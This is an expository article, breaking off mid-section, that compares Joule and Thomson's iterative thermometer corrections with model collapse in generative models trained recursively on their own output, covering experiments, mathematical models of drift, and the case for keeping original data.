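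| Round | Error before (degrees) | Misstatement of the 0.1-degree correction | Error after (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001 |

This is a contraction with $q = 1/100$. Every round reuses the plug measurements, just as every round of the square-root calculation reuses the number 2.

For air, using the wrong temperature in the formula matters even less. A round of correction multiplies a small error in $T$ by about $2\varphi$, which is about 1/4000 at 300 °C and normal pressure. Using 299.80 instead of 300 changes the correction by 0.00005 degrees. Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction, and for air at ordinary pressures they lost almost no accuracy by doing so.

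Chang thinks that, in principle, nobody can stop there. According to NYU, an experimenter has to show that the corrections keep getting smaller for every gas thermometer, since absolute temperature shouldn't depend on the choice of gas. Chang doesn't ask for more than that, and writes that "point-by-point justification of each and every step is neither possible nor necessary". This seems right for a contraction, where an error in one round shrinks in the next, but an error in the plug measurements enters in full in every round.

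The absolute temperature of melting ice is now put at 273.15 K. In one early set of calculations, an uncorrected air thermometer gave 272.43 and a carbonic acid one gave 268.47. The correction changed the air value to 273.27. It changed the carbonic acid value to 274.83 with Thomson's figures for the cooling, and to 273.48 with those of another physicist, Natanson. The hydrogen value moved away from the modern one, from 273.08 to 272.8. More rounds of correction would not have closed these gaps, because they came mainly from uncertainty in the measured heat of expansion. Between 1903 and 1908, calculations with better data on several gases all gave values between 273.1 and 273.2.

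Joule and Thomson's own value had been about 273.7. They were encouraged that two of their calculations, by different methods, agreed within a twentieth of a degree. They thought their value might be off by two or three tenths of a degree, but it was off by more than half a degree. Both calculations had used the same figures for how the pressure of air rises between 0 and 100 °C, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

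Gas thermometry still needs corrections of this kind. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) states in its guidance on the kelvin that accurate values require understanding how far the real system departs from the ideal model.

### When the loop would fail

The illustrative thermometer started only 0.1 degrees out. Suppose it had started 20 degrees out, with each degree of error in the scale still making the correction wrong by 10 per cent. The first round would then get the correction wrong by 200 per cent and leave an error of 40 degrees, and the second would leave 80. With a starting error of 10 degrees, the error would neither grow nor shrink. Regnault's work mattered because he had used comparability to select a type of thermometer that was already accurate enough to need only small corrections.

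Some instruments would be useless from the start. Water contracts as it warms from freezing, so the reading of a water thermometer in a stream of gas just above 0 °C would rise when the gas cooled, and the correction would have the wrong sign.

A false theory is harder to notice, because the rounds still converge. The 3 in the formula for $\varphi$ comes from the inverse-square rule. If a physicist wrongly assumed that the cooling was inversely proportional to the absolute temperature, the 3 would become a 2, and at a true 300 °C the procedure would converge to about 299.94. Joule and Thomson avoided that mistake by measuring the cooling at several temperatures. In 1854 they had based their formula on Regnault's data and the cooling of air at a single temperature, about 17 °C. They had then put the error of the constant-pressure thermometer at 300 °C at 0.44 degrees, more than twice the later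 figure of 0.20.

They also assumed that gases come to obey Boyle's law as they get very hot, meaning that pressure times volume is constant at a given temperature. Thomson called this assumption "certainly false" in a note he added to a reprint in 1879. The error had little effect at the temperatures they had studied, but it gave less reason to trust the formula at much higher ones.

### What the plug and the theory added

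It is possible to avoid the circle altogether. Let $\tau$ be the reading of any thermometer that gives each temperature its own number and never runs backwards, and let $c'$ and $\delta'$ be the specific heat and the cooling measured in that thermometer's degrees. The relation between cooling and volume then becomes

$$\frac{dT}{T} = \frac{(dv/d\tau)\,d\tau}{v + c'\delta'}.$$

If the thermometer's degrees are 1 per cent too long, it understates the cooling by 1 per cent and overstates the specific heat by the same factor, so the product $c'\delta'$ is unaffected. Adding up the right-hand side from melting ice to some other reading gives the absolute temperature there without repetition. This method requires measurements all along the scale, which physicists lacked at high temperatures. But it shows that the evidence came from the plug experiment and that repetition was only a convenient way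 to use it.

Joule and Thomson pointed out that even a complete record of the pressure of air at every volume and thermometer reading would give no information about absolute temperature. Regnault had compared gases using only measurements of this kind. Measuring the cooling gave Joule and Thomson information about absolute temperature that they could not have got from Regnault's thermometers, however closely those agreed.

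The other contribution was the theory that connects the cooling to absolute temperature. It rests on the conservation of energy and Carnot's result about engines, neither of which depends on air expanding evenly. The theory did rely partly on thermometer readings, since Joule had used them to measure how much work equals a given amount of heat, and physicists had used them to measure the specific heat of air. But these figures affect only the correction. A 13 per cent error in specific heat, which could have explained De Luc's whole discrepancy, would change the result for air at 300 °C by less than 0.03 degrees.

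Without the plug, an experimenter could only set $\varphi$ to zero. Putting the thermometer's readings back into $pv = RT$ would then give the same readings every time, so any scale, however wrong, would be a fixed point.

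## A closed loop: models trained only on earlier models' output

When generative models are trained on earlier models' output, they drift from one generation to the next. Each new model learns from a finite random sample of the previous model's output, which never matches its source exactly, and nothing in the next round corrects the mismatch. The loop is closed if no real data enter after the first generation and nothing outside the loop selects which outputs to keep.

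Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the founding experiment on model collapse. They released the paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2024.

### OPT-125m over nine generations

They used OPT-125m, a language model that Meta had already trained on a large body of text. It has 125 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

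The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. They then prompted the model with each block to generate the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations. This regime is called replacement because each generation trains only on the newest generated data. The researchers ran the whole sequence five times.

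Their main measure was perplexity on real test articles. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/34 has a perplexity of 34, the same as picking at random from 34 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

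OPT-125m started with a perplexity of 115 and reached 34 after training on the real articles. When the later rounds included no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54 to 62. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell from about 2.9 per cent to between 1.6 and 1.9 per cent. These models were still much better than OPT-125m before any of this training, and Shumailov and colleagues concluded that a model can learn some of the task from generated text.

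In a second experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, and the degradation was minor. These models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable.

Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, digitised the published curves. Perplexity jumps within one generation and then levels off. The plateau is lower when the models keep 10 per cent of the real data. If collapse means a loss that continues from generation to generation, the perplexity figures alone are weak evidence of it.

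Shumailov and colleagues used the first model, which was trained on real articles, to score the text its successors generated. Later generations produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, so the output was losing variety. They also introduced errors of their own, producing some text that the first model would almost never have generated.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

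The paper's sample prompt is a passage about who designed English parish church towers. The first model continues with Revival architecture and dates an 18th-century church to the late 19th century, so the output contained a contradiction before any model had trained on generated text. Generation 1 moves on to St Peter's Basilica, which it places in Rome or Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produces a list of languages, from English and French to Kazakh and Kyrgyz. By generation 9, the text describes a place with large populations of jackrabbits, listing the real black-tailed and white-tailed kinds alongside invented blue-tailed and red-tailed ones, and breaks off at "yellow".

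The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* includes output from two more generations, which doesn't fit a steady decline into nonsense. The generation 3 output twice places St Peter's Basilica in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, while the generation 7 output contains a made-up newspaper interview in good English.

Language models often repeat themselves, so the researchers tested whether repetition was causing the decline by rerunning the experiment with a penalty on repeated sequences. Perplexity was twice as high as in the original run, because the models avoided repeats by choosing worse continuations and their successors then learned from those.

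### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error that compound over the generations. The main one, statistical approximation error, arises because each model trains on a finite sample of the previous model's output, so some information can be lost at every generation. This error would vanish with an infinite sample.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the distribution. A single bell curve fitted to data with two humps will be wrong however much data there is. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model learns from the first model's output, which follows a single bell curve.

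Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from a biased method of adjusting the parameters or a poorly chosen objective. It can recur in every generation. The supplement analyses a case in which the procedure favours smooth estimates, and the estimated distribution gets simpler with each generation even when every sample is infinitely large.

A more flexible model may fit the true distribution better, but it may also fit the random quirks of the latest sample better and pass them on to the next model.

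Shumailov and colleagues also distinguish two phases. In early collapse, a model begins to lose the tails of the distribution. Shumailov told Gizmodo that models at this stage lose performance "on minority data". In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and usually varies much less. Early collapse is harder to notice because average performance depends mostly on common material.

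The supplement shows late collapse in much simpler models. One was trained to draw handwritten digits, and by generation 20 its pictures looked like a blend of all ten. Another was fitted to two clusters of points, using 1,000 samples per generation. Its fit was badly wrong by generation 50 and had almost no spread left by generation 2,000.

### How long a rare word lasts

A rare word can disappear in the same way as the rarest surnames in the parish register. If a word makes up a thousandth of a text, there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't appear in the next sample of 1,000 words, and a model that learns only from the word counts in that sample can't produce it.

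Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out what happens over many rounds. Each occurrence of a word leaves one occurrence in the next sample on average, but it may leave none, or several. The word dies out only when the lines descending from all its original occurrences have died out. If it occurred $\lambda$ times in a large original text, the chance that it has gone after $k$ rounds is about

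$$e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \qquad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}.$$

The formula gives these chances of loss:

| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

A word that is ten times as common lasts roughly ten times as long. The early losses are therefore mostly words that occur once or twice, and common words can seem safe for many generations.

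However, a word's share, averaged over all possible outcomes, never changes. As with the surnames, one word eventually replaces all the others, and each word's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. A word with a share of 0.001 has a 99.9 per cent chance of vanishing and a 0.1 per cent chance of replacing all the others, so its average final share is still 0.001.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested whether chance loss of this kind can account for the losses in actual models. Le first trained simple models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each later generation was trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks generated by the one before. After twelve generations, the Darwin models had kept 20 per cent of their rare words and the Melville models 18 per cent.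 A calculation from the word frequencies alone, with nothing adjusted to fit the results, predicted the same percentages.

### The help that pretraining gave

Le then repeated the experiment with OPT-125m and WikiText-2, but sampled each token from the model's probabilities and used no human text as prompts. Perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations. The calculation was no longer accurate. It predicted that 33 per cent of the rare words would remain, but 59 per cent remained.

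The likely explanation is that every generation started from the same copy of OPT-125m, already trained on Meta's original data. That copy could still produce rare words that had dropped out of the generated text. Le supported this with a further test on scientific abstracts, in which 30 per cent of each generation's data were real. Models that started from the original parameters each time levelled off, while models that continued from the previous generation's parameters kept getting worse at rare words.

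The founding experiment wasn't fully closed either. Shumailov and colleagues also trained each generation from a pretrained model. They took their prompts from the original articles and used real validation text to choose which model to carry forward. They noted that choosing models this way probably made collapse look milder than it would be in practice. All three practices gave later generations some access to the original data, even in the run that supposedly kept none.

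### The narrowing of a bell curve

The second standard example has no words in it and isn't about missing items. Take a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, draw 100 samples from it, calculate their mean and variance, and use those two numbers to define the next bell curve. Then repeat. With the usual unbiased estimate, the variance changes in each round by a random factor:

$$\sigma^2_{k+1} = \sigma^2_k \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{99}}{99}.$$

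Here $\chi^2_{99}$ is the sum of the squares of 99 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average is 99, so the factor averages 1 and the expected variance stays at $\sigma^2$ in every generation.

In almost every run, though, the variance goes to zero. The factor typically misses 1 by about 14 per cent in either direction. A rise of 14 per cent and a fall of 14 per cent don't cancel, because $1.14 \times 0.86$ is about 0.98. Two rounds therefore cost about 2 per cent of the variance, or 1 per cent a round. More exactly, the logarithm of the factor averages about $-1/99$, so after $n$ rounds the typical variance is about

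$$\sigma^2 e^{-n/99},$$

which halves every 69 rounds or so.

Both statements are true because a few runs pull the average up. The variance can't fall below zero but can grow without limit, and the rare runs in which it grows enormously offset the many in which it nearly vanishes. An approximate calculation that treats the logarithm of the variance as normally distributed shows this split between the average and the typical run.

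| Rounds | Average variance | Typical (median) variance | Runs wider than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 1 | 0.5 | 28% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.36 | 24% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.006 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 1% |

Anyone running the loop gets one run, not the average over all possible runs, so the typical figure is the one to plan around.

The centre of the curve wanders too. The mean of 100 samples is never exactly the mean of the curve they came from, and the next round takes the error as its new starting point. The supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* combines both kinds of drift into one measure, the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation. With $M$ samples per round, its expected value after $n$ rounds is about

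$$\frac{3}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{M}.$$

Each round, error in the mean adds $\sigma^2/M$ to the expected squared error, and error in the standard deviation adds half as much. With 100 samples, ten rounds give an expected squared error of $0.15\sigma^2$, so the new curve is typically off by around 0.4 standard deviations. With 10,000 samples, it is off by about 0.04 standard deviations. The formula is an approximation for large samples and holds while the number of rounds $n$ is small compared with the sample size $M$.

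Larger samples slow the drift but don't stop it. The total error stays bounded only if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds. For instance, if the sample size started at 100 and doubled every round, the total error would never exceed $0.03\sigma^2$, but round 20 would require more than 50 million samples.

With a fixed sample size, the mean stops drifting only when the spread reaches zero. Suresh and colleagues plotted 25 runs that started from the same distribution. The spread went towards zero in all of them, but the means settled at different values. Once the spread is zero, any value of the mean is a fixed point, so where a run ends is only weak evidence of the distribution it started from.

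Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a more general account in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*. They define forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's own predictions, beyond any change that new information justifies. A model's own output contains no new information for that model, so any change caused by training on it counts as forgetting. This explanation is tautological, as they acknowledge, but it identifies the source of the problem. It doesn't predict how quickly performance will suffer, and a model can forget in this sense without an immediate drop in performance.

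### Why experiments collapse faster than the theory

OPT-125m had degraded to writing about jackrabbits by generation 9, much sooner than the mathematics suggests. In the bell-curve example, the halving time grows in proportion to the sample size, so a million samples a round would give a halving time of nearly 700,000 rounds. Suresh and colleagues conclude that models trained on large samples may take very many generations to forget reasonably common words, provided the training procedure is close to optimal.

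The way researchers draw text from a model partly explains the result. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations (five in their case) as it generates text and returns the most probable one. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that such methods favour high-probability text over a representative sample of what the model has learned, and that the next model then learns and amplifies this skew. Because beam search filters out unlikely text in every round, the tail of the distribution disappears much faster than it would through chance alone. Beam search can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity also doubled in Le's experiment, which used plain random sampling.

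Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found a stranger cause, which was the reuse of a random seed. Programs that make random choices usually start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence of choices. Liu and Han trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own text, generated with a popular program called vLLM. When they gave vLLM one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every prompt received the same random draws, so the same words tended to be chosen at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training made those words more probable. If the next generation of models used the same seed, the same words were favoured again, by a larger margin.

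When the random seed was fixed at 42, the share of distinct four-word sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B's output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. Changing one line of the script so that each generation used a different seed left the share at 0.95, and giving each prompt its own seed kept it above 0.99. Seven of the eight models showed the same contrast between reusing one shared seed and using separate seeds.

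A repeated seed pushes the process the same way every round, unlike the errors behind the drift in the bell curve. Those are independent sampling errors, which push it in different directions from round to round, so the damage builds up slowly.

Liu and Han also examined the data released with one peer-reviewed collapse study. In one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times, about what a shared seed would produce in batches of 64. They didn't check how many other published results have this fault. The fault probably doesn't explain the founding experiment's result, since ordinary beam search makes no random draws. But a sudden loss of variety within a few generations may come from the software that generates the text rather than from recursive training itself.

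Without the repeated seed, five of the eight models drifted slowly, much as the theory predicts. After three generations, their perplexity had risen by a third in the mildest case and had about doubled in the worst. The other three models became incoherent. By generation 3, 93 per cent of the samples from Granite-3.3-2B contained a long run of symbols. Its variety score stayed near the maximum throughout because every piece of gibberish was different.

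### Fluency can outlast facts

The Granite result shows that a collapse can be visible on one measure but not on another. The reverse case, in which text can stay fluent after losing its factual accuracy, is more worrying for anyone who relies on a model's answers. Keisha, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025), using Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-following model from Google. They retrained it repeatedly on WikiText-2 material in which 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the text was generated, and tested each generation on 500 questions about geography, history, world religions and general facts.

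The paper describes three stages. In the first, the model answers reliably and in the requested form. In the second, it keeps to the form and sounds confident, but more of its answers are wrong. In the third, it stops following instructions, and its accuracy falls to 28 per cent or below, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. When trained on entirely generated text, the model entered the second stage within a few generations and went on to the third. With 25 per cent generated text, it reached the second stage only late in the experiment.

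One question asks what the kshatriyas and the shramanas, two groups in ancient India, jointly opposed. The correct answer is Brahminic orthodoxy. When half of the training text was generated, the model answered correctly in generations 1, 2 and 4. By generation 6 it was answering "Legalistic asceticism" with a probability of 0.90, which rose to 0.98 by generation 11. When all of the training text was generated, the wrong answer appeared in generation 2 and gibberish by generation 11. The original model had also answered this question wrongly, so the example illustrates the pattern but is weak evidence for it.

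The form of the prompt also affected accuracy. In a test on US history with half generated text, accuracy fell fast by generation 6 when the prompt included worked examples, but it stayed above chance until about generation 8 when the prompt only asked for a short answer. Accuracy on one form of prompt can therefore be a misleading measure of how much a model has lost.

Fluency might last longer than factual knowledge for the same reason that common words outlast rare ones. Almost every sentence in a text gives evidence about grammar, while a particular fact may appear only once. Le's experiments with invented facts fit this explanation. Le made up 2,000 people, assigned each a city and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived, with some real data in every generation. Accuracy barely declined for people mentioned hundreds of times in the text, but it fell substantially overall.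 With 30 per cent real data, the models named the right city for 19 per cent of people, against 55 per cent for models trained only on real data.

Models don't always lose factual accuracy first, as Granite showed when its output quickly degenerated into symbols. Keisha and colleagues tested only one model on five subjects. *SynthSentry* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that image and code generators also degrade when they train on their own output. It adds that, in theoretical work, the tail of the distribution is cut off rather than thinned evenly, so a measure based on averages may barely reflect the loss.

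### Distance from current practice

Developers do not train current models this way. OPT-125m was already small when the experiment took place. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, 1,400 times as many. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily reproduce the effect in larger models without a pretrained starting point, but they chose not to because of the carbon emissions. Their language experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about scale. Several studies have found that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

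Replacing the human text is the less realistic half of the set-up, because a developer who has such text has no reason to throw it away after one round. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes keeping some of it as a simple way to limit the damage. Le notes that most pipelines also filter generated text before training on it. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses arguing that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

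Shumailov and colleagues worried about the web, where developers collect text without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Generated text may come to dominate what they collect, but adding it doesn't delete the human text already there.

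## Keeping the original data

A developer who keeps the human text can train each new model on it together with everything that earlier models have generated, which researchers call accumulation. The developer has to keep all the data but doesn't need to know which items are real. The share of real data still falls every round. If each model generates as much data as the original set contained, real data make up half of the second training set and 1% of the hundredth.

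Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared accumulation with replacement on text, molecules and pictures.

### Stories, molecules and faces

The text experiments used TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, but they count as real data here because they come from the source that the later models had to imitate. Each generation was a small language model trained from scratch, without the pretraining that helped OPT-125m. Each model generated a new dataset as large as TinyStories, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it.

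The table shows the loss on held-out stories. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.2.

| Model | First model | Fourth model, accumulation | Fourth model, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, low-temperature sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
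| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Low-temperature sampling picks likely words more often than sampling from the model's own probabilities would. When each generation's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the tenth GPT-2 model reached a loss of 9.85 (a perplexity of about 19,000) with low-temperature sampling, compared with 2.91 (a perplexity of about 18) with ordinary sampling.

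Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could explain the difference. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version of replacement in which the generated datasets grew just as fast. The fourth GPT-2 model then had a loss of 2.18. The extra volume therefore accounted for about a third of the gap between 2.39 and 1.74, and keeping the older data accounted for the rest.

GeoDiff generates three-dimensional shapes for drug molecules. It started from 40,000 known shapes and went through eight rounds of training. When each round's generated shapes replaced the earlier data, its loss jumped in the first round that used generated shapes and then changed little. When they were added to the earlier data, the loss stayed roughly level.

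The image models were variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces. These models learn to compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from that list. Under replacement, they ended up drawing a single type of face. The error still rose under accumulation, but much more slowly, and the faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender. Glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The model could still rebuild a real photograph of someone in glasses or a hat, so it could represent these details even though it rarely produced them on its own.

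### Why the error stops growing

The simplest example is estimating an average. Suppose a source produces numbers with an unknown mean $\mu$ and a known variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates $\mu$ by averaging $M$ real numbers, with a random error $e_1$ of variance $\sigma^2/M$. It then generates $M$ new numbers from a distribution whose mean is its estimate and whose variance is $\sigma^2$.

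Under replacement, the second model averages only the new numbers, which adds a fresh error $e_2$ to the first one. After $n$ rounds,

$$\hat\mu_n = \mu + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n, \qquad \text{error variance} = \frac{n\sigma^2}{M}.$$

Under accumulation, model $n$ averages $n$ batches. The first $n-1$ batches average to the previous estimate, and the newest averages to the previous estimate plus $e_n$. Therefore

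$$\hat\mu_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat\mu_{n-1} + (\hat\mu_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat\mu_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}.$$

The newest error enters at only $1/n$ of its size, so it contributes $1/n^2$ of its variance. The total error variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The sum in brackets never passes $\pi^2/6$, about 1.645, however many rounds there are. With $\sigma = 1$ and $M = 100$, the typical errors (the square roots of the variances) are:

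| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with growing batches | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The middle column corresponds to the control experiment, in which model $n$ is trained on $n$ times as much data, all of it from the previous model. The sum becomes $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows very slowly but without bound.

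Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same contrast for linear regression, where a model predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of $d$ others. With $T$ examples per round and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected error under replacement is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n,$$

a result they took from earlier work. Under accumulation, the sum of $1/i^2$ takes the place of $n$, so the error is at most $\pi^2/6$ times what the first model had. *Context Collapse* proves the contrast for individual runs as well as for the average over runs.

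*Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, provided the datasets are large. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) derived the exact limit for a bell curve whose mean and variance are both estimated. With 100 samples a round, the expected squared error in the mean settles at 0.01637 of the original variance, compared with 0.01645 from the simpler calculation. The expected variance settles at 98.4 per cent of the original, whereas under replacement it shrinks towards zero.

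### What generated data cannot add

The first error, $e_1$, keeps its full weight in every later estimate. If the 100 real numbers happened to average 0.1 too high, every later estimate includes that 0.1 plus new errors. A hundred rounds of accumulation raise the typical error from 0.10 to 0.13. Ignoring the generated numbers would have left it at 0.10, and a hundred batches of real numbers would have reduced it to 0.01. An individual run may move closer to the truth by chance, but the person running it could not tell that it had.

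The archive also does not correct an estimate that has strayed. Each new error moves the estimate by $e_n/n$, and nothing in the next round reverses the move. The estimate settles only because these moves get smaller, whereas a contraction would bring every starting point to the same answer. In the example, the estimate typically ends about 0.08 from its first value, whatever that value was.

The same limit applies to the parish register. If the clerk keeps every register and draws new names from all of them, a surname in the first register can't vanish, because its original entry is still there. But a surname left out of those first 1,000 entries by chance will stay missing, however many registers the clerk adds.

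Accumulation therefore preserves knowledge without increasing it. Thermometry advanced through new measurements: Regnault heated actual thermometers and learned that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass give different readings. He could not have learned this by keeping De Luc's readings and generating more numbers like them.

The TinyStories results seem to contradict this, since the loss fell from 1.82 to 1.74 under accumulation. The likely explanation is that the first model hadn't yet learned all it could from the real stories. Averaging a batch of numbers once captures all the information they contain about the mean, but a neural network can learn more from further passes over the same data. In a smaller run, on a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth model, while training the first model on the same real stories three times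 instead of once lowered it to 1.99.

Generated data can also help by smoothing. Kazdan and colleagues tested kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps to approximate the distribution. Accumulated data sometimes improved the fit, because generated points filled the gaps between real ones. This works when the source is smooth, but smoothness is an assumption of the method, and the generated points provide no evidence for it.

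In another experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, on mixtures of real and generated text. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a modest amount of generated text lowered the loss on real text. With more real examples, generated text almost always raised the loss, and removing all the generated text sometimes helped more than doubling the real data.

### Smoothness and fixed budgets

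Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, asked what accumulation needs in order to work. They studied maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Their positive result requires three main conditions:

- The set of possible outcomes is the same whatever the parameters.
- Small changes in the parameters change the probabilities only gradually.
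- The data carry some information about every parameter.

If these conditions hold near the true parameters and each batch is large enough, every model stays close to the truth with high probability, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The required batch size grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately.

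Without the conditions, a model can collapse in the second round even with all the original data still in its training set. In one example, the real source spreads numbers evenly between 0 and 1, and the model has a parameter $\alpha$ whose correct value is 0. Raising $\alpha$ moves a little probability from the top of that range to the region between 2 and 3, partly into a spike that gets drastically narrower and taller as $\alpha$ grows. Fitting the model to $n$ real numbers gives an $\alpha$ of about $1/(2n)$, which is nearly correct. For large $n$, however, there is about a one-in-five chance that this model generates at least one number between 2 and 3 among its $n$ outputs. The next fit can then place the spike exactly on that number and choose a much larger $\alpha$, which makes the number so probable that it outweighs the $n$ real ones in the fit.

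That example has to be tailored to the sample size. Barzilai and Shamir also built a family of distributions that collapses for any sample size, after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as one likes. They call both constructions artificial and think a collapse of this kind is unlikely unless small changes in the parameters can transform the model. Their examples show that keeping the original data is not always enough, but they are weak evidence that language models would fail this way.

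Accumulation can also fail before training. Analysts with thousands of possible predictors, such as gene measurements, often rank them and discard most before fitting a model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that labels generated by earlier models can change this ranking until a relevant predictor is discarded, after which no later fit can use it. Accumulation avoids this only if the relevant predictors still rank high enough on the pooled labels to be kept. Adding data makes the estimated ranking more precise but can't by itself correct a wrong ranking.

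A more practical difficulty is that the archive grows every round and the available computing power may not. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested training each model on a fixed-size random sample of the whole archive, in five settings that ranged from bell curves to language models. The loss was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

In the averaging example, the hundredth model would train on 100 numbers, of which only one on average would be real. Its typical error would still be about 0.17, compared with 0.13 for full accumulation and 1.0 for replacement, because the sample comes from an archive whose average has barely moved.

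### The dispute over definitions

Whether accumulation prevents model collapse depends on how a researcher defines collapse. The table applies four of the eight definitions in *Position* to the bell curve and the parish register.

| Model collapse means that... | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| error rises at all above that of real data alone | Yes | Yes, by up to 28% in the example |
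| error grows without limit | Yes | No |
| the spread shrinks to zero | Yes | No |
| rare outcomes disappear | Yes | Depends on the training procedure |

*Position* describes how two teams drew opposite conclusions from one graph. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator repeatedly while keeping the real images. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted any increase in error as collapse and concluded that a fixed set of real data delays collapse but cannot prevent it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth in error as collapse, and cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids it.

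The founding paper, by Shumailov and colleagues, has a similar problem. It doesn't define early or late collapse as unlimited error, but its proof for the bell curve shows that the distance from the original distribution grows without limit. As *Position* points out, the distance grows without limit because the mean drifts, while the shrinking spread adds only a limited amount.

*Position* also argues that the catastrophic predictions assume unrealistic conditions, above all that developers delete all earlier data after each round. In practice, developers have trained on more data each time. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. Developers also filter their data better than before, and the leading laboratories already hold large collections of human text. Under such conditions, *Position* predicts no catastrophic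 or unlimited rise in average error.

This forecast weights each study by how realistic its assumptions seem. That is a matter of judgement, and three of the four people who made it had also worked on *Collapse or Thrive?*. But the central point about deletion doesn't depend on the weighting. The proofs of unlimited error assume that new data replace the old, and in the same models the error stops growing when the data accumulate.

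Its argument about timescales is weaker because it concerns total collapse, which happens last. Items that occur only once start to disappear in the first round of replacement, however large the dataset is. In a model like the parish register, the expected number of rounds until only one name remains is proportional to the size of the register multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original names. With a quadrillion tokens of text, that would allow trillions of models before total collapse.

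### Rare items when average error is bounded

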